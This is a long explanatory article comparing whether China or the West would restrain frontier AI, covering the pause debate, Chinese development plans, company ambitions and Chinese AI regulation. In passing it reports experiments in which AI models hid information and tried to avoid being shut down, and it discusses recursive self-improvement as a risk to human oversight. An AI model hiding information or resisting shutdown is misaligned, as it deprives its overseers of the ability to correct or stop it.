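# Would China Hold Back on AI for Ethical Reasons? Chinese and Western Restraints Compared

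## What is being claimed about China, and what would count as holding back?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to Fortune's (2026) report on that year's AI Index from Stanford University, American developers built 50 of the top models and Chinese developers built 30. Since early 2023, scientists, politicians and some executives in the West have proposed slowing this work down because they fear that people will lose control of such systems or put them to terrible uses. The most common reply is that the West might slow down for ethical reasons but China would not, so Western restraint would only give China the lead.

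Restraint is any decision not to build an AI system that one could otherwise have, to delay or slow its development, or to limit its use. It is unilateral when one country holds back without a binding promise that others will do the same.

### The argument and its premises

In April 2023, a month after an open letter had asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, experts told a US Senate subcommittee that a pause would give China the upper hand. Kasperowicz's *AI pause cedes power to China, harms development of 'democratic' AI* reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, opposed the idea and asked whether Americans should "expect that other competitors around the world would consider taking a break." JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he did not know whether the government could pause AI that seemed to be getting out of control, because China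 might not pause too.

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, holds a narrower version of this claim. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that he would support pausing frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone.

The argument runs several claims together, and each needs its own evidence:

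1. **The West could slow down.** Western governments have the power to delay frontier AI and might use it for ethical reasons.
2. **China would not.** Its leaders would not hold back on ethical grounds, and nothing else would make them hold back either.
3. **China could carry on alone.** Its companies could keep advancing without American models to learn from or American chips to train on.
4. **The lost time would matter.** A Western pause would last long enough for China to take the lead, and the lead would bring lasting power.
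5. **A Chinese lead would be worse** than the dangers that a slowdown was meant to avoid.
6. **No agreement could bind both sides.** If one could, the West would have a choice besides racing and falling behind.

People who share a conclusion often disagree about these premises. Amodei accepts that a one-sided delay would be damaging but leaves room for an agreement. In September, 17 Democratic senators also left room for one when they asked President Trump to seek common testing rules with Xi Jinping and to consider a mutual pause (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin went further in an interview, calling for an immediate American pause and a halt to sales of advanced chips to China (Popli, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, 2026). With fewer chips, Chinese companies could do less on their own during an American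 pause.

The premise about China's intentions gets less scrutiny than it deserves. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a poster called DMMF complained of hearing "If we don't build AGI, then China will" in nearly every conversation about a pause. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. DMMF doubted the claim because China was short of advanced chips and because powerful AI might threaten the ruling party itself. One person who had spent almost a decade in China replied that the country seemed no more worried about global catastrophe than any other, and that a government far from AGI can profess restraint without giving anything up. Another asked why leaders who already use AI to keep power would see it as a threat. The point about professing restraint is the most useful of these. Chinese companies have since come close enough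 to the frontier that holding back would mean giving something up, so what Beijing does now is better evidence of its intentions than what it said when it was far behind.

### Four ways to forgo an AI system

A government or company can decide never to build a certain kind of system. This is the most complete form of restraint and the hardest to observe, because there is no product to examine. The evidence would have to be a law against the research, a refusal to fund it, or an abandoned project.

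It can also build a system and delay its release. Anthropic did this in the spring of 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model it judged too dangerous for general release because of its skill at breaking into computers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China compared that decision with one by the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Five months after Anthropic's decision, Zhipu had an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and an American developer judged it comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. That judgment comes from a competitor, and the committees used it to argue for tougher policy, but Zhipu did publish the model and no Chinese regulator stopped it.

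Banning certain uses of AI is a milder form of restraint. A state can let companies build and sell a model but forbid them to use it to judge job applicants, for example. Such bans can be strict and protect people well without delaying more capable models.

Slowing the frontier means training less powerful models, or training powerful ones later, across a whole country or industry. Most advocates of a pause want this kind of restraint, and the argument about China is mainly about it. Chinese bans on particular uses would therefore not refute the argument, however many there were. Nor would European bans of that kind show that Europe had slowed the frontier.

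All four involve a choice, which excludes the many delays that are forced on companies. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. Sources quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. They added that a new US rule on renting chips in overseas data centres could push the launch into 2027. Z.ai did not choose this delay, so it should not count as Chinese restraint.

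### Four motives, often mixed

A moral principle may lead someone to hold back even when going ahead would be safe and profitable. Someone who holds back for fear of accidents wants the system but does not trust it yet. A government may also restrain AI to keep political control, because a chatbot that talks freely about the ruling party threatens that party. The fourth motive is foreign pressure. Gul (2026) recounts in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, paused the worldwide rollout of its video generator Seedance after Hollywood studios threatened to sue. ByteDance could have gone ahead, so the pause counts as restraint, but it is not evidence that the company acted on moral principle.

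Cost is another non-ethical reason for holding back, and it applies to both China and the West. Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI and global governance, notes that OpenAI suspended a large computing project in north-east England in April 2026 because British electricity was too expensive. Neither that decision nor ByteDance's was made for ethical reasons.

The same act can serve several motives. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must complete a filing (a registration and security assessment) with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public AI services. Under standards that took effect in November 2025, the company tests its model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, found that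 some of these risks match international concerns about harm to users, while those at the top of the list include "undermining national unity". If a company delays a release until its chatbot passes, the delay protects both users and the Party, and an outsider cannot tell how much of it is due to each motive.

For a Western government deciding whether to slow down, whether China would hold back matters more than why. If China held back only because its leaders feared for their own rule, the West would still not be slowing down alone. People who argue that China would not hold back for ethical reasons often treat this as if it meant that China would not hold back for any reason. Motive matters more for predicting how long restraint would last, since a government that acts under foreign pressure may stop holding back once the pressure ends.

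### Why "AI safety" is a treacherous translation

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It covers an aircraft that does not crash, a network that keeps hackers out and a state that suppresses its enemies. In his essay, Zhou uses *anquan* for national defence, computer networks and dangerous biology. Under a single heading on *anquan* risks, he puts deepfake fraud next to experiments in which AI models hid information and tried to avoid being shut down.

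The ambiguity has led to a dispute about what Chinese companies have promised. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge whose Chinese title uses *anquan* where the English version has "safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw in it a surprising consensus with Western developers on preventing catastrophe. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote more generally that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Alex Colville of China Media Project disagreed. He pointed out that ten of the signatories had helped draft the testing standards for the filing. Those standards put political security, the official term for protecting the Party's rule and the political system, ahead of everything else. When he asked chatbots from Zhipu and DeepSeek to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, both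 replied with statements about the government's good work and named no programme.

Colville offers strong evidence about what regulators test for, but weaker evidence about what the signatories fear, because a company can obey a censorship rule and also worry about losing control of its models. Translating the Chinese term as "safety" can make a text about censorship sound like one about accidents, while "security" can make a real concern about accidents sound like police language. The only way to tell which is meant is to check which dangers the document lists.

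### Who decides in China

"China" in the argument stands for several bodies with different jobs.

| Body | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Party leadership | The Politburo and its Standing Committee, under Xi Jinping, set the overall line, including the balance between growth and security. |
| State Council | China's cabinet issues national AI plans and regulations and directs the ministries. |
| CAC | It writes rules for online content and public AI services and decides which services pass the filing. |
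| TC260 | The national technical committee for cybersecurity standards turns broad rules into tests and publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework. |
| NDRC | The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, drafts economic plans and steers large investments, including those in computing capacity. |
| Ministry of State Security | The intelligence and counter-espionage service decides what to investigate as a threat to the state. |
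| National People's Congress | The legislature passes national laws, in practice along lines the Party has settled. |

The state matters more to any Chinese slowdown than this list suggests. Gul counts three American companies at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) but dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. If competition law let them, the three American chief executives could slow the American frontier a good deal by agreeing among themselves, but no three Chinese chief executives could do the same in China.

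### How far behind China is

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trailed American ones in 2026 range from about two months to nine. In data from 2023 to December 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute, found an average gap of seven months and never less than four. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, though DeepSeek had said three to six, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that June model about level with an OpenAI model from the previous December. Then the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public American models in one test of web coding and prompted the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one index in July to ninth by mid-September,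 according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In October, Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, put the gap at two to three months in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). By late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Percentages make the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller than it is. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%, on Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers. The percentage means little because Arena scores, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero. A 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. The gap is wider on harder tests. In CAISI's July evaluation, GLM-5.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on school competition mathematics,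 but on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language it scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. How capable Chinese models are at cyberattacks is disputed. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models in July, but the House committees concluded in November, after Zhipu's newer model, that a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in that field. In late 2026 Chinese models probably lag by several months overall, though they are much closer in some fields.

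The lag also depends on what American companies do. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found Chinese developers using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. If American laboratories stopped developing new models, their Chinese rivals would have nothing newer to copy and might slow down whether or not they wanted to, but they would probably not stop. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and within weeks of its release in June 2026 it was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to AI.

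## What does the Chinese state want from AI?

Since 2017, China's government has set out its aims for AI in three main documents: a national development plan, a 2025 policy that officials call "AI Plus", and the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030. These documents are better evidence of the government's priorities than of its conduct. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the newest plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society points out that five-year plans now give broad guidance and leave officials flexibility in how to meet the goals. Local officials still pursue the targets, sometimes to excess.

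### Three plans, from catching up to everyday use

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, when related industries were to exceed 10 trillion yuan (about $1.5 trillion). The plan conceded that China still lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

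The 2030 date still features in American debate. *An anon asks the question*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, quotes OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". That is a fair description of China's ambition, but the planners wrote five years before ChatGPT, and much of what they had in mind was speech recognition, driverless cars and automated factories.

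In August 2025 the state shifted its emphasis from inventing AI to using it. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the AI Plus policy, covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for China to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The policy does not explain how to measure adoption. Since smart devices include AI-equipped phones, computers and cars, much of the increase could come from people replacing old devices. AI use is already widespread by another measure. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reported more than 700 million users of generative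 AI in June 2026, 98 million more than in December.

The National People's Congress passed the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. In the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. The new plan aims for research spending to grow by more than 7% a year and for core digital industries to rise from 10.5% of GDP to 12.5% by 2030, according to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Planners classed both targets as "anticipatory", but those for grain, energy and clean air as "binding". None of the 20 headline indicators measures AI itself.

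The new plan also has a more confident tone. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), researcher Meicen Sun recalls that five years earlier, China's science policymakers still mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States.

The three documents divide their space in similar ways:

| Document | Growth and adoption | Self-reliance | Safety |
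|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | Most of the text, from farming and courts to cities and defence | Chips, algorithms and basic theory, as weaknesses to repair | An opening paragraph on risks and two of six "guarantee measures" |
| AI Plus, 2025 | The first six of 14 items, and much of the rest | Mainly item 9, on chips and computing | Mainly item 14, with shorter passages on law and global governance |
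| Five-Year Plan, 2026 | Most of the part on digital development | "Unconventional measures" for chips and basic software, and an independent system of hardware and software | Mainly one of nine sections in the part on digital development |

The documents emphasize different dangers. The 2017 plan raises concerns about jobs, privacy, social stability and, in one passage, "robot alienation". It calls for laws, ethical norms and security assessments on the same timetable as its industrial targets. AI Plus deals with opaque models, biased algorithms and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The Five-Year Plan adds risk management over a system's whole life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. None of these passages limits how capable a model may become or names a condition under which developers should stop.

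An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts China's language of national mission with the language of risk in the EU's AI Act and the White House's 2022 AI Bill of Rights. The contrast with the United States is now weaker than the one with Europe, because US policy has since changed. Chorzempa finds striking similarities between the Five-Year Plan and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to speed up its development and spread. China's plan is therefore no more proof that China would never hold back than the American plan is proof that the United States never would.

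### How the state pushes

Beijing steers AI companies mostly through financial incentives. Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, argues that the state makes its preferred choices the cheapest ones rather than telling companies which models to build or which chips to buy. The Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that run Chinese AI chips. Zhipu adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the new plan was final, because public contracts had in effect begun to require it. These incentives also protect China against American export controls on advanced chips.

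Small companies get help with computing costs. The new plan encourages governments to buy computing services and companies to lease capacity, and some cities issue vouchers that pay part of the bill for rented processors. AI Plus promises more "patient capital" (money from investors who can wait years for a return) and arrangements for sharing losses. Triolo reports that some large banks are aiming for about 30% growth in loans to innovative companies. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan (about $530 billion) by the end of 2025, but that total covers every kind of technology, and frontier AI can account for only a small part of it.

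Local governments have their own incentives, and competition between them produces waste as well as growth. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes how they raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without checking whether the local grid could supply them or whether anyone needed them. Many state bodies also run their own machines instead of renting from large cloud companies. The rate of cloud use among Chinese organisations is about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. This leaves many small sites competing for the same scarce chips. They are poorly suited to training a frontier model, which takes a great many chips working together. The new plan therefore pools computing in a national network, puts construction under tighter central coordination and orders feasibility studies for very large clusters.

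The state also supports open-weight models. The State Council encourages universities to give students credit for open-source work and to recognise it in staff assessments. In his essay on AI governance, Zhou presents cheap, downloadable models as a distinctively Chinese path and notes that they cost a fraction as much as comparable closed American models. Sun offers a more commercial explanation, that giving models away and competing on efficiency makes sense for a company short of computing power and happens to suit the state. Chorzempa adds that the plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to close their models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes a newer aim, to write the rules for AI as well as build it, and widespread use of open-weight Chinese models abroad would also help Beijing with that.

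American spending is much larger, and more of it is private. The Guardian's *China Lags Behind the U.S. in AI Frontier* (2026) put China's investment in AI infrastructure at $100 billion in January. Zhou gives $500 billion for Stargate, an American plan for several years of mostly private investment in data centres. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also describes American technology companies as putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. Chinese developers have begun to raise large sums too. Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026) reports that DeepSeek was seeking at least $12 billion in October 2026.

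### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

In his March 2026 Brookings commentary, Kyle Chan thinks it is misleading to speak of a single AI race. He says Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI in physical machines, while American companies bet on AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that Beijing's strategy puts long-term development ahead of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work.

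The official texts give this view considerable support. AI Plus sets numerical targets for adoption but none for model capability, and it never mentions AGI. The Five-Year Plan mentions it only in a clause about "exploring pathways towards general AI". Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, notes in the DigiChina forum that the government's 2026 work report omitted AGI, which suggests to her that officials see it as a longer-term goal. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is also ambiguous. It can mean general-purpose AI, without the comparison to human intelligence that American definitions of AGI usually make.

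On the other side, Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025) traces the goal of AGI to a Politburo session in 2018 and to programmes that Beijing and several provinces began in 2020. In its account, frontier research and adoption strengthen each other. Advanced models give the state control over a powerful technology, and their use across the economy pays for them and builds support for the Party. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that in 2017 one could safely read the ambiguous Chinese term for AGI as "general-purpose AI", but the new plan lists it separately from general-purpose language models, so it presumably means something more.

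That reading of the plan is sound, and another passage supports it. In a list of frontier research projects, the planners propose to build "a brain-inspired general intelligence system". The proposal is about brain science, not language models, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the government cares only about applications.

AI Plus sets targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035 that concern devices, agents and the wider economy, so Jamestown's argument is weaker where it describes them as linked to AGI. The South China Morning Post concluded that the policy "stops short" of pursuing AGI, though it thought the sections on models and computing showed ambitions beyond immediate applications.

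The view that Beijing is uninterested in advanced AI is also out of date. In December 2024 The Diplomat reported that many researchers in China thought the government had yet to "wake up" to it. But the government mentions AI 52 times in its main economic plan and is studying the construction of very large computing clusters, so it now takes at least some of advanced AI seriously.

Most likely, Beijing wants frontier models and is funding the conditions that produce them, but has not made its strategy depend on reaching AGI by a certain date. In a crash programme, the state would probably concentrate chips and researchers in one or two laboratories and put AGI ahead of adoption. The published policies instead spread support over many companies, regions and uses.

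Both sides of the argument about pausing tend to overestimate how much this matters. A government can doubt that AGI is near, or that it would bring a decisive victory, and still push for better models every year because they make factories and laboratories more productive. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no clear finish line. If Chinese leaders agree, they have less reason to risk everything on a sprint, but also no obvious point at which to stop.

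### What the companies say they are building

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is much less ambiguous than the planners about wanting AGI. He spoke to investors for nearly four hours in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, published it with a warning that neither Liang nor the company had confirmed it and that some names and numbers may be wrong because software had transcribed the recording. Its central point, that Liang is committed to AGI, has some separate support. A month before the leak, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that he had repeatedly told investors of this commitment.

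In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek has taught its models to reason in stages and is now working on agents. The next step he describes is continual learning, which would let a model keep acquiring knowledge and skills after its initial training, followed by models that begin to improve themselves and, last, robots. He treats sales to consumers and businesses as by-products of this work. He puts DeepSeek's computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 high-end Nvidia chips, roughly a tenth of what the leading American companies have, and says this shortage also limits how many experiments his researchers can run.

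Liang often talks of "restraint", which could easily be mistaken for support for slowing AI. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) connects the word with low profit margins and open models. According to the transcript, DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months. Liang limits profit in order to move faster at the frontier, and he believes that sharing DeepSeek's work improves the odds of reaching AGI.

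Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has similar ambitions but says more about their dangers. In a letter to staff in July 2026, he committed the company's resources for two years to long tasks, systems of autonomous agents, complete self-training and safety governance. *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (Zimubang 字母榜, 2026) explains the commitment to safety governance as a recognition that people must limit AI once it surpasses human intelligence. Two days before the letter, Zhipu had sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), and it planned to spend all the money by the end of 2027. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported in November that Tang sees recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, as a critical path to AGI but also a source of new risks for human oversight.

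Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was superintelligence able to improve itself. The Jamestown Foundation treats Alibaba's plans for a global computing network as a sign that Beijing sees AGI as a source of international power, although a cloud company has commercial reasons to expand abroad whatever the state thinks. Tencent's position is more financial. It is backing DeepSeek's new funding round, but it may want a stake in a fast-growing company without sharing the founder's vision.

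Officials have heard these ambitions directly. At the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum in March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI model, told an audience that included major policymakers that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes this as part of a wider turn among Chinese developers towards a goal that American companies already treat as a priority. Anthropic is working on self-improvement too, but it has also called for "the option" of a temporary global pause. Among these Chinese leaders, Tang came closest to that position by warning about oversight, while still planning to continue.

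DeepSeek and the Chinese state differ most in what they put first. AI Plus begins with laboratories, factories and farms, while Liang regards customers as a side effect of research. The Five-Year Plan lists robots with AI among the industries of the future, alongside quantum technology and nuclear fusion, but Liang leaves robots until the end. Costigan thinks Liang is allowed to talk about AGI in public as long as pursuing it does not become the whole country's approach. For now, their aims rarely conflict. DeepSeek needs domestic chips, which the state wants to promote, and its cheap open models help with the state's adoption targets, even though Liang sees the models as steps towards something else.

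### What a slowdown would cost Beijing

If China stopped training more capable general-purpose models for several years but kept using and improving the ones it had, most of AI Plus could continue. Hospitals, schools and factories have not yet made full use of the models of 2026, and making those models cheaper or adapting them to particular jobs would count towards adoption. The targets for agents would be more at risk, because agents that often fail at long tasks will not reach 90% adoption for useful work.

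The goal of self-reliance in chips would also survive. Chinese manufacturers would still need better equipment, memory and software, and a few years without new frontier models would give them time to catch up. They would lose some orders for the largest training clusters, but hundreds of millions of users would still need computing every day. The new system of risk monitoring would, if anything, become easier to build while the models weren't advancing.

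The 2030 goal of world leadership would suffer most, though how much would depend on what the United States did. If China stopped alone, it would in effect give up leadership in frontier models, and foreign users of its open models would gradually move to better ones. If both countries stopped, China would stay some months behind in the most capable models but could still try to lead in robots, manufacturing and low-cost services, which the planners also value. In either case, AI for science would suffer too. The State Council wants AI to speed up major discoveries, and more capable models would probably produce more of them.

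DeepSeek and Zhipu would lose much more from a frontier pause than the state would. Liang has told investors that DeepSeek's purpose is AGI, and Zhipu has raised money to spend on self-training and autonomous agents by the end of 2027. Both companies would still have products to sell, but a pause would halt the work their founders care about most.

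## What does Chinese law require of AI companies?

China has no single AI law. Companies' duties come from a handful of regulations, most of them written by the CAC since 2022, and from older laws on networks, data and research. The CAC's first two AI regulations covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) explains that the safety assessments in these regulations were meant to keep politically sensitive material from spreading and to protect citizens' economic and social rights. Extreme risks were a marginal concern. Later regulations have added many duties, but most duties still begin only when a company offers a product or service to the public.

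| Rule | Date | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | In force March 2022 | Register algorithms that can sway public opinion; let users turn off personal recommendations | Warning, then 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) |
| Deep synthesis provisions | In force January 2023 | Label deepfakes, check users' identities, seek consent from people whose face or voice a user edits | Whatever existing laws provide |
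| Interim measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Lawful training data, security assessment, filing, control of content | Existing laws; otherwise a warning, then suspension of the service |
| Science and technology ethics review measures | In force December 2023 | Committee approval for sensitive research | Orders to correct, loss of public research money |
| Labelling measures | In force September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated material | Whatever existing laws provide |
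| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Secure networks, remove banned content; new article on AI | Up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) in the gravest cases |
| Rules on human-like companion AI | Draft December 2025 | Protect users from dependence and self-harm | In the draft, existing laws; otherwise a warning, then suspension |

### Before and during training

The earliest check can come at the research stage. Under the ethics review measures, which the science ministry and nine other bodies issued in 2023, a company or university whose AI research touches on sensitive ethical questions must set up a committee and get its approval before starting the work. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, highlighted this at the time as a new requirement on research and development for certain uses of AI.

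Outside experts must then review the committee's decision for three kinds of AI project: systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms able to mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake. A general-purpose language model would most naturally fall into the second category. Nothing on the list refers to the ability to carry out cyberattacks or to the computing power used in training.

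In principle, this part of the regime is best placed to stop a dangerous model before anyone builds it. But the company appoints its own committee, and a company competing with rivals has little reason to choose members who would block its projects. In May 2026, TC260 added ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications, which the law firm Morrison Foerster lists as non-mandatory.

The rules on training data are firmer. The generative AI measures require providers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it. In February 2024, TC260 set numerical thresholds for part of this. Before collecting from a source, a developer must sample it and exclude it if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Staff then check at least 4,000 items from the finished collection by hand, and at least 96% must be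 acceptable.

Following the data rules costs money and staff time but does not limit how large or capable a model can be. "Illegal or harmful" data mostly means the kinds of content that a public chatbot must also avoid, so the rules work as an early stage of content control. The heaviest fine a developer is likely to risk at this stage comes from the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. A company can be fined far more for mishandling personal data than for anything the generative AI measures punish directly.

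### How the filing test works

A company must complete the CAC's filing before launching a service that could influence public opinion, which regulators take to include almost any public chatbot. The company prepares three banks of questions. The largest covers the 31 kinds of risk, another has at least 500 questions the model should refuse to answer, and the last has at least 500 it should not refuse.

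The pass marks in TC260's 2024 requirements, on which the national standard of November 2025 builds, are as follows:

- **General content:** testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the main bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- **Refusals:** they draw at least 300 questions that call for a refusal, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
- **Over-caution:** they draw at least 300 questions that deserve an answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

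The last bank includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. Without it, a developer could pass by making the model refuse every question about China. The regulator wants chatbots to discuss the country in an acceptable way, which takes more work than blocking a list of words. Companies must also have such a list, with at least 10,000 keywords.

The company sends its results, question banks, keyword list and data-labelling rules to the provincial office of the CAC. Officials there test the model themselves and pass the file to Beijing for a decision. An app that calls a model already on the register needs only a simpler local registration.

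The 31 risks fall into five groups: breaches of "core socialist values" (the Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues), discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None of these groups covers dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws in a bank's software, but a model could fail for discussing a politically sensitive historical event.

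The Cyberspace Administration of China had approved 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by late 2025. In 2023, before the approval system was running, the big companies had to keep their chatbots from the general public for months, but filing has since become routine.

### What escapes the filing

Article 2 of the generative AI measures excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size, test it and use it in its own research without filing. The measures also do not cover sales to foreign customers, though other laws may.

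This is the most important gap in the regime for anyone worried about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside a company, with models writing code and running experiments to develop the next generation. Zhipu could make substantial progress on its plan for "complete self-training" before the filing system applied to any of it.

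The exemption for research was deliberate. The CAC's April 2023 draft did not include it. That draft would also have required generated content to be true and accurate, a standard no language model could meet, and would have given companies three months to retrain a model that produced banned content. After industry and academics objected, seven government bodies issued a softer text in July. The final measures commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*), but the research exemption clearly favors development.

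The measures are awkward to apply to open-weight models. If DeepSeek runs a chatbot for people in China, it must file because it is providing a service. If it uploads a model's parameters for anyone to download, it isn't itself generating anything for the public, and whoever uses those parameters to build a public chatbot must meet the CAC's requirements.

### Content, labels and life after launch

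A provider remains responsible for what its model produces after passing the test. The generative AI measures ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the national image or undermines national unity, alongside terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful falsehoods. A provider that finds illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model by retraining or other means, and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can also ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works.

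Since September 2025, China has required two kinds of label on most AI-generated material. The explicit label is one people can see or hear, such as a line of text, a mark on a picture, or a Morse-code rhythm that spells "AI" in audio. The hidden label is in the file's metadata and identifies the company that made the material. Social media platforms must check for this metadata and warn viewers when they find it. If it is missing but the platform detects other signs of AI, the platform marks the item as suspected AI material. A provider may leave out the explicit label at a user's request, but must keep a record for at least six months.

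The labels address a real problem of fraud and deception. They also help the authorities trace who made a video they dislike.

The rules on companion AI address a different kind of harm, the attachment people form to a chatbot that behaves like a friend or lover. The CAC's December 2025 draft required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent before a child could use an emotional companion, and a person to take over the conversation when a user spoke explicitly of suicide. Providers with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users would have to conduct a security assessment. The two-hour reminder works against a company's interest in keeping people talking, so here the state was willing to give up some commercial growth for users' welfare. The draft did not limit the underlying model's capabilities.

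### Enforcement in 2026

Regulators have mostly targeted accounts, apps and individual pieces of content. In the first stage of a three-month campaign that began in April 2025, the CAC dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that cloned voices or removed clothing from photographs. In February 2026 it announced penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a crackdown on unlabelled AI material. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) confirms that enforcement intensified during the year and attributes this to the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

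Penalties for companies have usually been modest. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing found that an AI writing site had produced banned content. The office gave the operator a warning and made it switch off the writing function for 15 days.

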